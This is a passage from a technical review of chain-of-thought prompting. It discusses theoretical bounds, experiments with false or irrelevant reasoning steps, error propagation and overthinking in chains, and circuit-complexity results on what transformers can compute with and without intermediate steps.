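Their example of a high L is the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?". The demonstrations fit both capitals and largest cities, so the answer could be Washington or New York, and changing a single demonstration could change the model's answer. With "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul", only largest cities fit, and small changes to the prompt matter less. In the latent-variable theory, the first pair of demonstrations leaves the relative probabilities of the two tasks at their prior values, while the second pair identifies the task. L therefore plays a role similar to uncertainty about θ.

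The bound grows exponentially in the square of L. In the full theorem, κ is at least 4, so the multiplier on the training loss is at least 4 when L is 1, 256 when L is 2 and 262,144 when L is 3. The full theorem also adds a term of at least 2.5, which the informal version omits. If the outputs are probabilities, the loss can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative even for a model that made no errors in training.

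A much simpler argument always gives a tighter bound than the full theorem. Since L limits the total change in loss along the line, the loss on the new prompt is at most the loss on the training prompt plus L. The theorem still predicts that a model will do worse on an unseen prompt if it did badly in training, if the prompt is far from the training data, or if the demonstrations are ambiguous. It doesn't predict how much worse, and none of the experiments measured L.

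The experiments support the predicted direction. In one test, Qwen models had to name a country's sport or a person associated with a company. Tong and colleagues compared demonstrations that pointed clearly to one rule with demonstrations that fitted several, and tested both on the same pool of questions. With eight demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 60% on sports when the demonstrations were clear and 20% when they were ambiguous. On people, it scored 85% and 65%. Bayesian averaging predicts the same difference, so the result does not favour the new bound over the older theory.

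Another test compared three versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, two of them fine-tuned on six-digit addition in different ways. The fine-tuned versions did better on six-digit sums, but as the numbers grew to ten digits, all three fell to similarly low accuracy.

### Splitting a task into familiar parts

For a prompt with worked demonstrations, Tong and colleagues replace the single term with a sum over K subtasks:

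ℓ(z) ≤ Σ_k constant × exp(L_k²) × (largest training loss at step k)

Splitting a task into steps can greatly reduce the bound. If L is 3 for the whole task, the exponential is about 8,100, while the exponentials for three steps with L = 1 add up to about 8. But if every step is as ambiguous or unfamiliar as the whole task, the sum is three times the exponential for the whole task.

The full version of this theorem has an extra term, the difference between the model's final answer and the ideal model's final answer when each follows its own chain. The theorem does not bound this term, which is the error a user cares about most. The informal sum is therefore a reasonable heuristic for which decompositions should help, but there is little proof for it.

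Tong and colleagues tested the heuristic on seven-digit addition. Llama 3.2 could already add shorter numbers, and they fine-tuned it on 20,000 six-digit sums. They then compared two ways to work out 1,234,561 + 1,323,212:

| | Familiar decomposition | Unfamiliar decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Split | take off the last digits, 1 and 2 | take 1,000,000 off each number |
| Main sum | (123,456 + 132,321) × 10 | 234,561 + 323,212 |
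| Other sum | 1 + 2 | 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 |
| Result | 2,557,773 | 2,557,773 |

Accuracy was much higher with the familiar decomposition than with direct answering, but lower with the unfamiliar one. Adding demonstrations, up to five, reduced accuracy further for the unfamiliar decomposition.

Tong and colleagues say the second decomposition leaves the original difficulty in place, but its main sum also has six digits, a length the model had practised. A more important difference is that they fine-tuned the model further on the steps of the first decomposition but not on those of the second. The experiment therefore shows that written steps help when a model has practised them and can hurt when it has not. It does not show that a model can find a new arrangement of old skills without training on that arrangement.

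### Misleading instructions

A prompt can also be unusual because its instruction contradicts its demonstrations, as in "1 − 2 → 3; 4 − 5 → 9". Tong and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to these cases too. A single wrong instruction multiplies the odds against the true task by a fixed factor, just as an unusual question does, and adding demonstrations shrinks those odds exponentially.

When each demonstration has its own wrong instruction, such as a minus sign in one and "product" in the next, the misleading evidence can grow with the number of demonstrations. Tong and colleagues' bound then no longer shrinks, though the model's error can still fall because the bound is only an upper limit. In the Bayesian model, the true task still becomes the most probable if each example provides more evidence for it than the wrong instruction provides against it. Xie and colleagues' condition on the awkward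 joins between demonstrations is similar.

They measured how strongly the operator symbols affected Qwen3-235B's output, using up to 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition. When every plus sign was replaced with a multiplication sign, the effect started large and faded as demonstrations were added, but when the wrong symbols varied, the effect grew.

### Three combinations out of four

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, they argue that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down when problems differ even moderately from that data. They trained transformers from scratch on an artificial task so that they could control exactly what the models had seen.

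Each question gives a string of letters and the labels of two operations. One operation, which we can call *shift*, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. The other, *rotate*, moves the first letter to the end. To shift and then rotate APPL, the model writes NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. The prompt contains no demonstrations, so the labels alone identify the task.

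On combinations included in training, the models were right every time. On new ones, they gave the following results:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct steps | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| shift–shift, shift–rotate, rotate–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |
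| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the models carried out the operations in the order they had learned. The answer was still right because these two operations give the same result in either order.

The first two rows are the most informative because the models had seen both operations in both positions, as in the experiment of Wang, Chang and Wu, and got the intermediate step right. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models then followed the most similar pattern from training. In the first row, a shift always followed a rotation during training, so a model could fit all its training data by learning that rule, without using the second label after a rotation.

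The tiny success rate supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues trace the few correct answers to strings such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. The two operations give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%. A model that always applied the wrong second operation would therefore be right about as often as these models were.

Replacing shift with an operation that reverses the string gave slightly better results, but the models still completed fewer than 10% of the new chains correctly.

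### Length and format

Models trained only on strings of four letters scored 0% on strings of three or five letters. They tended to add or remove letters to match the length used in training. Accuracy improved when Zhao and colleagues packed the training text so that it exposed the models to more varied lengths.

They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their artificial data. Both scored 100% on the combinations in training:

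| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One operation, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.09% | 0.22% |

The models' failure on single-operation questions is striking, since they had carried out a single operation as the first half of every training example. The noise results are harder to interpret because the noise could insert, delete or overwrite parts of the question, including the letters the models had to transform.

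Zhao and colleagues also report 0% accuracy on operations that never appeared in training. No learning method could have avoided this failure, because a model trained from scratch has no information about what an unfamiliar label means. Tests of reasoning are fairer when training has shown every part, as with new combinations of known operations or new arrangements of known letters. Accuracy on the new letter arrangements also fell to zero.

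The paper's theorem adds little to these results. It bounds the test loss by the training loss plus 2BΔ and a sampling term, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. For a combination that never occurred in training, Δ is 1, so the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss.

### Do small synthetic models represent large ones?

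Small models trained on strings of letters may not represent large models trained on ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial task lacks the richness and ambiguity of language. To address the concern about size, they repeated the tests on models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, which all showed the same pattern, and fine-tuned the two pretrained models.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Yin and Wang's three-layer transformers, given a worked demonstration, assembled chains that had appeared in training only as overlapping fragments. Zhao and colleagues' main test, by contrast, had only two operations and three trained combinations, so training did little to make a model learn the operations as separate, reusable parts. Wang, Chang and Wu's model improved as it was trained on more of the 64 combinations, which also suggests that variety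 in training matters.

The fine-tuned models had a similar limitation. They had learned a great deal about letters and alphabets, but the operations had arbitrary labels that only the fine-tuning examples defined. A test that described each operation in words would show whether the models can combine familiar operations.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a model quickly learned a new combination after fine-tuning on a set in which only about 0.015% of the examples came from that combination. They take this as further evidence that models need to have seen similar patterns. The result is equally consistent with a model that could already carry out both operations and only needed to learn to follow the second label.

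Subramani's results on multi-hop questions are more encouraging for current large models, since GPT-6 Astra often combined known facts in ways that training text is unlikely to contain. But those questions were in plain English and relied on facts that had probably appeared in many contexts in the model's training text, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained their models on each operation in at most three combinations.

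## Wrong and uninformative steps

Most of the demonstrations so far contained steps that were true and useful. But a demonstration can also contain false steps, or true ones that have nothing to do with the answer. Even after perfect demonstrations, a model can make a mistake in its own chain.

### True but irrelevant steps

Hu and colleagues invented a task called CityEquation, in which each city stands for its longitude, rounded to a whole number and negative in the western hemisphere. "Paris + Beijing" is 118, because Paris is at 2 degrees and Beijing at 116. They gave GPT-4, now an old model, ten demonstrations followed by a new equation, and repeated this for 200 equations built from 20 large cities. The answers in the demonstrations were always correct, and only the steps changed:

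| Steps in each demonstration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Both longitudes, with the rules for rounding and signs | 81.5% |
| (a) The first city's longitude only | 70.5% |
| (b) Population, ethnic make-up and median age of both cities | 2.5% |
| (c) The same facts, plus the first city's longitude | 66% |
| (d) The same facts, plus both longitudes | 80% |

The useful steps mainly showed GPT-4 what the puzzle was about. With answers alone, it sometimes inferred the wrong rule. For "Sao Paulo − Cairo", it subtracted time zones and gave −5 instead of −78. Hu and colleagues report that with the full steps, only rounding errors remained, as task inference predicts. For example, GPT-4 rounded Moscow's longitude of 37.6 degrees to 37 instead of 38.

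The irrelevant facts did little harm when the steps also included the longitudes. Version (d) scored only three questions below the fully informative version, and (c) only nine below (a), and chance could explain either difference. Accuracy fell sharply when the irrelevant facts were the only steps. Given "Sydney − New York", GPT-4 listed the populations, ethnic groups and median ages of the two cities and then answered −2 instead of 225.

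All six prompts ended with an instruction to explain the steps concisely, so GPT-4 wrote steps even after answer-only demonstrations and could include the longitudes. The 59.5% is therefore not a score for direct answering. After the demographic demonstrations, GPT-4 copied their pattern and reached its answer without writing anything useful, so the 2.5% may be close to what it would have scored by answering directly. Hu and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without written steps, and we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the useful steps and how much from adding misleading ones.

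The drop from 59.5% to 2.5% doesn't contradict Proposition 11, whose guarantee for worked demonstrations holds only on average over tasks and prompts. CityEquation with demographic steps is a single, unusual task, since text rarely gives a city's population before calculating with its longitude. If accuracy fell by 57 points on one task in ten and rose by 22 on each of the others, the average would still rise by about 14 points.

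But averaging does not explain the collapse, because irrelevant steps would not harm an ideal Bayesian model. GPT-4 evidently needed the longitudes written out.

### False steps in the demonstrations

In 2022, two groups replaced the correct steps in demonstrations with false ones and found that most of the benefit remained. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested altered versions of existing demonstrations, including those of Wei and colleagues, on text-davinci-002.

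One demonstration asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The false version calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the right answer, 39.

The researchers also tried shuffling the parts of the correct steps and replacing the steps with ones about a different problem. The table shows results for 800 GSM8K questions and for Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

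| Steps in the demonstrations | GSM8K accuracy | Bamboogle F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Correct | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| False | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Correct but shuffled | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| About a different problem | 11.0 | 23.9 |

With false steps in the demonstrations, the model kept about three quarters of its gain over answer-only demonstrations on both tests. The paper's figure of 80–90% is a ratio of the scores themselves, not of the gains. The model also didn't imitate the false reasoning, and when its answer was right, its steps were almost always sound.

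On GSM8K, prompts with steps from a different problem did worse than prompts with no steps. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the model's solutions in this condition and found that 15 had little to do with the question. These solutions resemble GPT-4's demographic answers in CityEquation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the substituted steps on GSM8K also ended in the other problem's answer.

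False steps did harm, though much less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues conclude that correct and false steps probably don't differ systematically in their effect, but their figures suggest that they do. On 196 of the GSM8K questions, exactly one of the two prompts led to the right answer. It was the prompt with correct steps 134 times and the one with false steps 62 times. If the prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a million trials.

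In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) tested a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM with false steps, including wrong dates and incorrect sums such as 5 + 3 = 7.

| Task | Answers only | Correct steps | False steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Working out dates | 31.6% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 71.1% | 93.7% | 46.0% |

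The sports task is to judge whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The correct steps are that Murray plays basketball and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. The false version names the wrong sport for the activity.

The exception probably occurs because the false step changes the rule being demonstrated. After a slip such as 5 + 3 = 7, a reader can still see that the method is to add the numbers. In the sports task, the method is to check whether two sports match, so a demonstration that pairs a basketball player with a soccer activity and keeps the answer "yes" is evidence for a different rule. Accuracy fell slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, which would make sense if the model sometimes applied that rule.

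*The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) also reports gains from demonstrations with misleading steps, and attributes them more to the chain's length than to its accuracy. Length alone can't be enough, because Wei and colleagues' row of dots didn't help and the long demographic passages in CityEquation did worst.

### False steps and newer models

More recently, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*. They swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in GSM8K solutions, and shifted the dates in a date task by 30 days, but kept the final answers correct. The false steps again made little difference with four or five demonstrations, but with 40 they cut accuracy by about half on both tasks.

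On a third task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, even many false steps did little harm. Reversed answers were much more harmful, and as the number of demonstrations with "yes" and "no" swapped grew, the model began to swap them too.

Bayes' rule predicts a delay of this kind. Suppose the odds start at a million to one against a task whose solutions have swapped operators, and each false demonstration triples the odds in favour of that task. After five demonstrations, the odds are still about 4,000 to one against it. After 13 they favour it, and after 40 ordinary arithmetic is practically ruled out. These numbers are invented, and the real decline was more gradual, but a theory in which the steps' content doesn't matter would predict no decline.

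*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found, in contrast, that the accuracy of recent strong models on mathematics stayed stable when the demonstrations were noisy or irrelevant. Even correct demonstrations did not improve the models' reasoning. The paper attributes part of their apparent benefit to scoring, because a common evaluation tool reads only the final digits of a reply and can miss a correct answer in an unexpected layout. With corrected scoring, prompts without demonstrations consistently did better than prompts with them. The disagreement with Yang and colleagues may come from differences in the strength of the models or the number of false demonstrations.

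Sound steps can mislead too, if they belong to a different problem. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copied steps from demonstrations with similar wording. In one case, a demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The new question, about divisibility by 22, used the same digits. The model reused the equal sums without deriving them from the test for divisibility by 11. (If the number uses each digit once, the two sums do have to be 18, so the copied step was right by luck.)

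### A known task or just a format?

There are two explanations for why false steps often work nearly as well as true ones. The first is that demonstrations only need to point to a task the model already knows. The step 45 − 6 = 39, with its unexplained 6, is improbable under any arithmetic task, so it largely cancels out of Bayes' rule. The rest of the demonstration, which contains a word problem, some sums about chocolates and a final number, still points to ordinary arithmetic.

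The other explanation is that demonstrations only set a format, in which some sentences about the question come before the answer. The model then solves the problem with skills from pretraining and doesn't need to infer anything from the demonstrated steps. Wang and colleagues lean towards this view, and *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* takes it further. It also fits Kojima and colleagues' finding that an instruction with no worked examples gives most of the gain.

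These explanations are hard to separate because a format can be part of the task variable θ. CityEquation helps separate them because its demographic and fully informative versions have nearly the same format, listing facts about two cities and then giving the answer. The demographic version scored 2.5% and the fully informative version 81.5%, so the content of the steps clearly mattered there. The model can't tell from "Paris + Beijing" alone that cities stand for longitudes, but in GSM8K the task is already clear from the question, so there is little left to infer.

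I think this favours task inference over a pure format account, but it weakens one part of the theory. Hu and colleagues attribute the advantage of worked demonstrations to a larger separation λ, meaning that the steps reveal more about the task. If three quarters of the gain on GSM8K remains when the steps are false, most of it probably comes from getting the model to write its own steps rather than from what the demonstrated steps reveal.

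### A slip in the model's own chain

What happens after the model itself writes something false? Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, treat a chain as a series of smaller questions. A fixed *chain rule* forms each subquestion from the original question and all the earlier subquestions and answers, and the model then answers it. For 7 × 26, there are four:

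1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

Training a model only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition would not include problems like 7 × 26, but it would cover every kind of subquestion in the chain.

Let f be the model's answers and g the correct ones. Let Q* be the final subquestion if all the earlier answers are right (here 140 + 42), and let Q be the final subquestion that the model actually reaches. Then, averaged over questions,

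error ≤ distance( f(Q), f(Q*) ) + distance( f(Q*), g(Q*) )

This follows from the triangle inequality, assuming that the chain gives the right answer if every step is correct. The first term measures how far the model's earlier mistakes have moved its final answer. The second term is the model's error on the correct final subquestion. This error should be small if that subquestion resembles the training data, in which case the chain has helped by turning an unfamiliar question into a familiar one.

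If the model makes one mistake and gets everything else right, the two terms are as follows:

| Mistake | Final subquestion | Answer | Cost of going astray | Error on the correct final subquestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 2 = 15 | 150 + 42 | 192 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 × 6 = 43 | 140 + 43 | 183 | 1 | 0 |
| 140 + 42 = 183 | 140 + 42 | 183 | 0 | 1 |

The early mistake throws the final answer off by ten times as much as the others do because the next step multiplies it by ten. If we score answers only as right or wrong, all three mistakes count the same.

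Writing the chain is worthwhile if its total error is smaller than that of answering directly. A model that would guess 150 for 7 × 26 gets closer to the correct answer with the chain, even if it writes 7 × 2 = 15 as one of the steps. But if the model already answers 7 × 26 correctly without the chain, writing it out can only introduce mistakes.

### Bounded, linear and exponential growth

How far a mistake spreads depends on two sensitivities. Let φ be the most that the model's answer can change for each unit of change in the question. Let ψ be the corresponding limit for the chain rule, which says how strongly a change in earlier questions and answers can affect the next subquestion. Let e be the model's largest error on any question. (Zhang and colleagues take the maximum over all possible questions, but their proof needs only the subquestions of the correct chain.)

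With K subquestions, and with error measured as the distance between answers, their bound is

cost of going astray ≤ e × (r + r² + … + r^(K−1)), where r = φψ

as long as φ is at least 1 or ψ is at most 1. For e = 1, this gives:

| Subquestions | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 4 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 19 | 1,048,574 |

If r is below 1, old mistakes fade and the total error stays bounded however long the chain gets. If r is 1, each mistake persists at its original size, so the total grows linearly. If r is above 1, mistakes grow at every step and the total grows exponentially. In the 7 × 26 example, the multiplication by 10 has a sensitivity of 10, but it happens only once, and the final addition passes the error on unchanged.

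When φ is below 1 and ψ is above 1, the product r alone doesn't determine whether the bound keeps growing. If φ = 0.25 and ψ = 2, r is again 0.5, but the full formula gives 128 instead of 1 for ten subquestions, and the bound doubles with every further step. The model's answers would dampen a mistake, but the chain rule can build one wrong subquestion directly from another without using the answers in between, doubling the discrepancy each time.

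Zhang and colleagues prove that no smaller bound holds in general by constructing chains that reach this one. They also show that some limit on the sensitivities is necessary. If the model, the chain rule or the measure of error can jump in response to a tiny change, the resulting error can be as large as the error measure allows, even for a model that is almost exactly right on every question. Suppose a shop takes 20% off orders above $100. If the correct total is $100.00 but the model writes $100.01, the chain applies the discount and the final answer is wrong by about $20.

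Multi-step word problems often contain such thresholds, which limits how reassuring the bound is. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate φ or ψ for any language model, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two sentences. Their theory also assumes a fixed number of steps and no randomness. Since the bound describes the worst case, it doesn't account for the possibility that a model later corrects an error such as 7 × 2 = 15.

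### When more steps increase the error

*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates the average error itself as a function of the number of steps, for a much simpler kind of task. Each task consists of D unknown weights, and each demonstration gives D random inputs and their weighted sum. The model has to estimate the weights, which play the role of θ. Its steps are successive estimates, and each one becomes part of the prompt for the next. Unlike the hidden steps z in the earlier sections, these steps are about the task rather than one particular question.

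The model is a single attention layer in a simplified, linear form. Pretraining teaches it one way to improve an estimate, described by a matrix A, and the model then applies the same improvement over and over. Starting from an estimate of zero, the error after t steps is

w − ŵ_t = (I − AS/α)^t w

Here w contains the true weights, ŵ_t contains the estimates, S summarises the inputs in the demonstrations, I is the identity matrix, and α is the number of demonstrations per unknown weight.

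Each step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix, which roughly means that each component of the error is multiplied by its own fixed factor. A component with a factor of 0.5 soon vanishes. If the demonstrations contain no information about a component, its factor is 1 and it never changes. If the learned improvement overshoots badly, the factor's absolute value is above 1 and the component grows.

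The outcome depends on α and on τ, the number of pretraining tasks per unknown weight. There is a critical value τ_c, which itself depends on α and on the noise in the pretraining data:

| Pretraining tasks | Demonstrations | Error as the chain gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| τ above τ_c | α above 1 | falls exponentially to zero |
| τ equal to τ_c | α above 1 | falls to zero slowly, as 1/√t |
| τ above τ_c | α below 1 | levels off above zero |
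| τ below τ_c | any | eventually grows (overthinking) |

When α is below 1, the prompt has fewer equations than unknowns. With half as many demonstrations as weights and a very large number of pretraining tasks, half of the initial error remains no matter how many steps the model takes, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to remove it.

With enough demonstrations and unlimited pretraining tasks, adding demonstrations makes each step reduce the error more. If the pretraining data contain no noise, each step multiplies the error by about 0.89 with two demonstrations per weight, 0.64 with four and 0.22 with 16, ignoring a factor that changes more slowly.

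Overthinking takes some explaining, because the error first falls. Suppose that 99% of the initial squared error belongs to a component that halves at every step, and the other 1% to a component that grows by 10%. After t steps, the squared error is

0.99 × 0.25^t + 0.01 × 1.21^t

It drops from 1 to 0.025 after four steps, then rises, and by step 25 it is larger than at the start. The growing component was present from the start but was at first too small to notice.

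The new tasks in this model come from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks, so overthinking doesn't require an unfamiliar question. It occurs because pretraining on too few tasks leaves A slightly wrong, and repetition magnifies the inaccuracy. As τ approaches the critical value τ_c from below, the best number of steps grows in proportion to 1/(τ_c − τ). Halving the gap between τ and τ_c doubles the best number of steps but reduces the lowest achievable error by only about 29%.

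More demonstrations can even cause overthinking. Without noise in the pretraining data, the formula for the critical value when α is above 1 simplifies to

τ_c = 1 + (α + 3) / (α(α − 1))

This formula gives a critical value of 1.6 for four demonstrations per weight and 7 for one and a half. A similar formula for α below 1 gives 6 for half a demonstration per weight. The critical value grows without limit as the number of demonstrations per weight approaches one. A model with 6.5 pretraining tasks per weight would level off with half a demonstration per weight but eventually overthink with one and a half.

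These results describe the limit in which the numbers of weights, demonstrations and pretraining tasks all grow together. Takanami and Pehlevan derive the boundary between the regimes using a mathematical condition they have not proved, although their simulations agree closely with it. They also trained less restricted models with 50 weights and up to 20 steps. Models with ordinary softmax attention went through the same kinds of behaviour, but their errors fell more gradually than the theory predicts.

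The theory fits repeated refinement of one estimate better than a written solution, where each step usually does something different. Still, Yang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models' accuracy when they used long solutions from reasoning models as demonstrations. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.0% with an average of 114 tokens, 82.5% with 377 and only 62.0% with 702. The larger Qwen2.5-32B base model kept improving, from 81.0% with 150 tokens to 87.8% with 511. But the long demonstrations came from three different models, so they differed in more than length.

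## Rival explanations: more computation and easier training

A model can identify the task correctly and still fail to answer correctly without intermediate steps. It may be unable to do enough computation before its answer begins, or it may not have learned during training to answer without those steps. Neither problem involves inferring a task from demonstrations, so both explanations compete with the latent-variable theory.

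### Layers, tokens and shuffled cups

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another before the model produces a token. Widening the network lets it do more operations in parallel but doesn't raise this limit. Writing out an intermediate step allows a longer chain of dependent operations, because the result enters the bottom layer as a new token and passes through all the layers again.

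Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone shuffles them repeatedly:

| Shuffle | Cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the first to the end | A C D E B |
| Swap the last two | A C D B E |
| Swap the first two | C A D B E |

If the model writes the row after every shuffle, each step needs only the previous row and one shuffle, however long the list is. To answer directly, the model has to combine all the shuffles inside its layers. Counting how often each shuffle occurs isn't enough, because the order matters. Swapping the order of the first two shuffles would give C B D E A instead of A C D E B.

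A direct answer doesn't need one layer per shuffle, though. The model could merge each pair of neighbouring shuffles into a single rearrangement, then merge the results in the same way, and so on, which takes only 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

### What the theorems prove

The formal results compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their size grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Their gates can take any number of inputs and can test whether a majority of them are 1. In NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems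 in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Tracking five objects through a list of shuffles is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, fixed-depth circuits of polynomial size can't do it for lists of every length.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ and the network stores each internal value with about log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input, then for any fixed depth and any polynomial Q, there is a problem size n at which no transformer of that depth and of width at most Q(n) can answer every question directly. When the transformer writes out intermediate steps, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, and the width does not have to grow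 with the problem.

They also proved that transformers of fixed size can write out the steps of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by solving smaller, overlapping subproblems in order. The proof assumes that small networks can approximate each operation and that the number of subproblems grows at most polynomially.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps, with similar precision:

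| Steps for an input of length n | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, which need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² time or more than proportional-to-n memory |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

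A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one pass. The cup problem is an example, since the machine only has to remember the current row. Linear chains therefore let a model solve problems that it can't solve by answering directly, again assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Logarithmic chains may add very little. A model using them can't determine whether one point in a network of one-way links is reachable from another unless L = NL, which most theorists also doubt. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem on which logarithmic chains help.

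The positive results in the last two rows assume idealised attention that averages equally over the best matches. They also assume that a token cannot attend to itself, and they slightly generalise the usual rescaling of values between layers.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why short chains add so little. Ten steps with two options each allow only 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit could check them all in parallel. When the number of steps grows with log n, the number of possible chains grows only polynomially, so the circuit stays within the same class.

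Li and colleagues prove that longer chains, by contrast, let a transformer of fixed depth simulate any circuit with T gates by writing about T steps. Each step looks up a gate's inputs, calculates its output and writes it down. The transformer's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length, to keep track of positions. The construction allows a different transformer for each input length, so it does not give a single one that works for every length.

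One of Li and colleagues' comparisons needs no unproved assumption. If a transformer stores every number with a fixed number of bits, it can directly answer only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably can't decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, but the same kind of transformer can if it takes a linear number of intermediate steps. For the cup problem at the higher precision of log n bits, Li and colleagues again assume TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, and their proof covers only fixed-point numbers.

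### Have recent proofs changed the assumptions?

AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory in late 2026, but none of the following results decides whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The most closely related is the proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply. As the blog Computational Complexity explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), these circuits could be much weaker than ordinary logic circuits, so the result does not separate the corresponding classes of logic circuits.

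*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, describes a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how long it takes to solve logic puzzles. The theorems above don't use that hypothesis. *Open No More* (2026), on the same blog, reports a proof that randomness gives no extra power to algorithms with logarithmic memory. That proof doesn't settle whether L equals NL or P. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that it equals neither.

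The same post reports an algorithm that multiplies n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. This matters for a side result of Merrill and Sabharwal, that linear chains can't handle all context-free languages (the kind that describe nested brackets) unless a computer can parse those languages in about n² time. The best known parsing method takes as long as matrix multiplication, so this algorithm would bring parsing time closer to n² but not down to it.

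One new theorem removes the need for an assumption in some cases. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that more steps always add power once there are at least n of them. Write CoT(t) for the problems solvable with about t steps and TIME(t) for those an ordinary computer can solve in about t time. From Merrill and Sabharwal's results,

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊊ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹)

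The middle relation is a classical theorem that a computer can solve more problems when its time limit is sufficiently larger. This shows that t⁹ steps can solve more problems than t steps. Le and colleagues reduce the exponent from 9 to anything above 1 by adding meaningless symbols to the input, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. They show that if a small increase in steps didn't let the computer solve more problems, further increases wouldn't either, and repeating this argument eventually contradicts the result for t⁹.

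Some problems cannot be solved in a linear number of steps but can be solved in n^1.01. A direct answer uses even fewer steps, so it can't solve them either. This result does not depend on an unproven conjecture, but the proof uses total running time and does not show that direct answering fails for lack of depth. The theorem also does not compare direct answering with a linear chain. The conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would settle that comparison.

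### From unlimited inputs to real questions

All these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls this a useful abstraction, since a real model's context window is large but fixed. For inputs of a fixed size, the impossibility results don't set a minimum number of layers. If one layer could do one round of merging, 20 layers could combine about a million shuffles. None of these theorems rules out answering GSM8K's short problems without intermediate steps.

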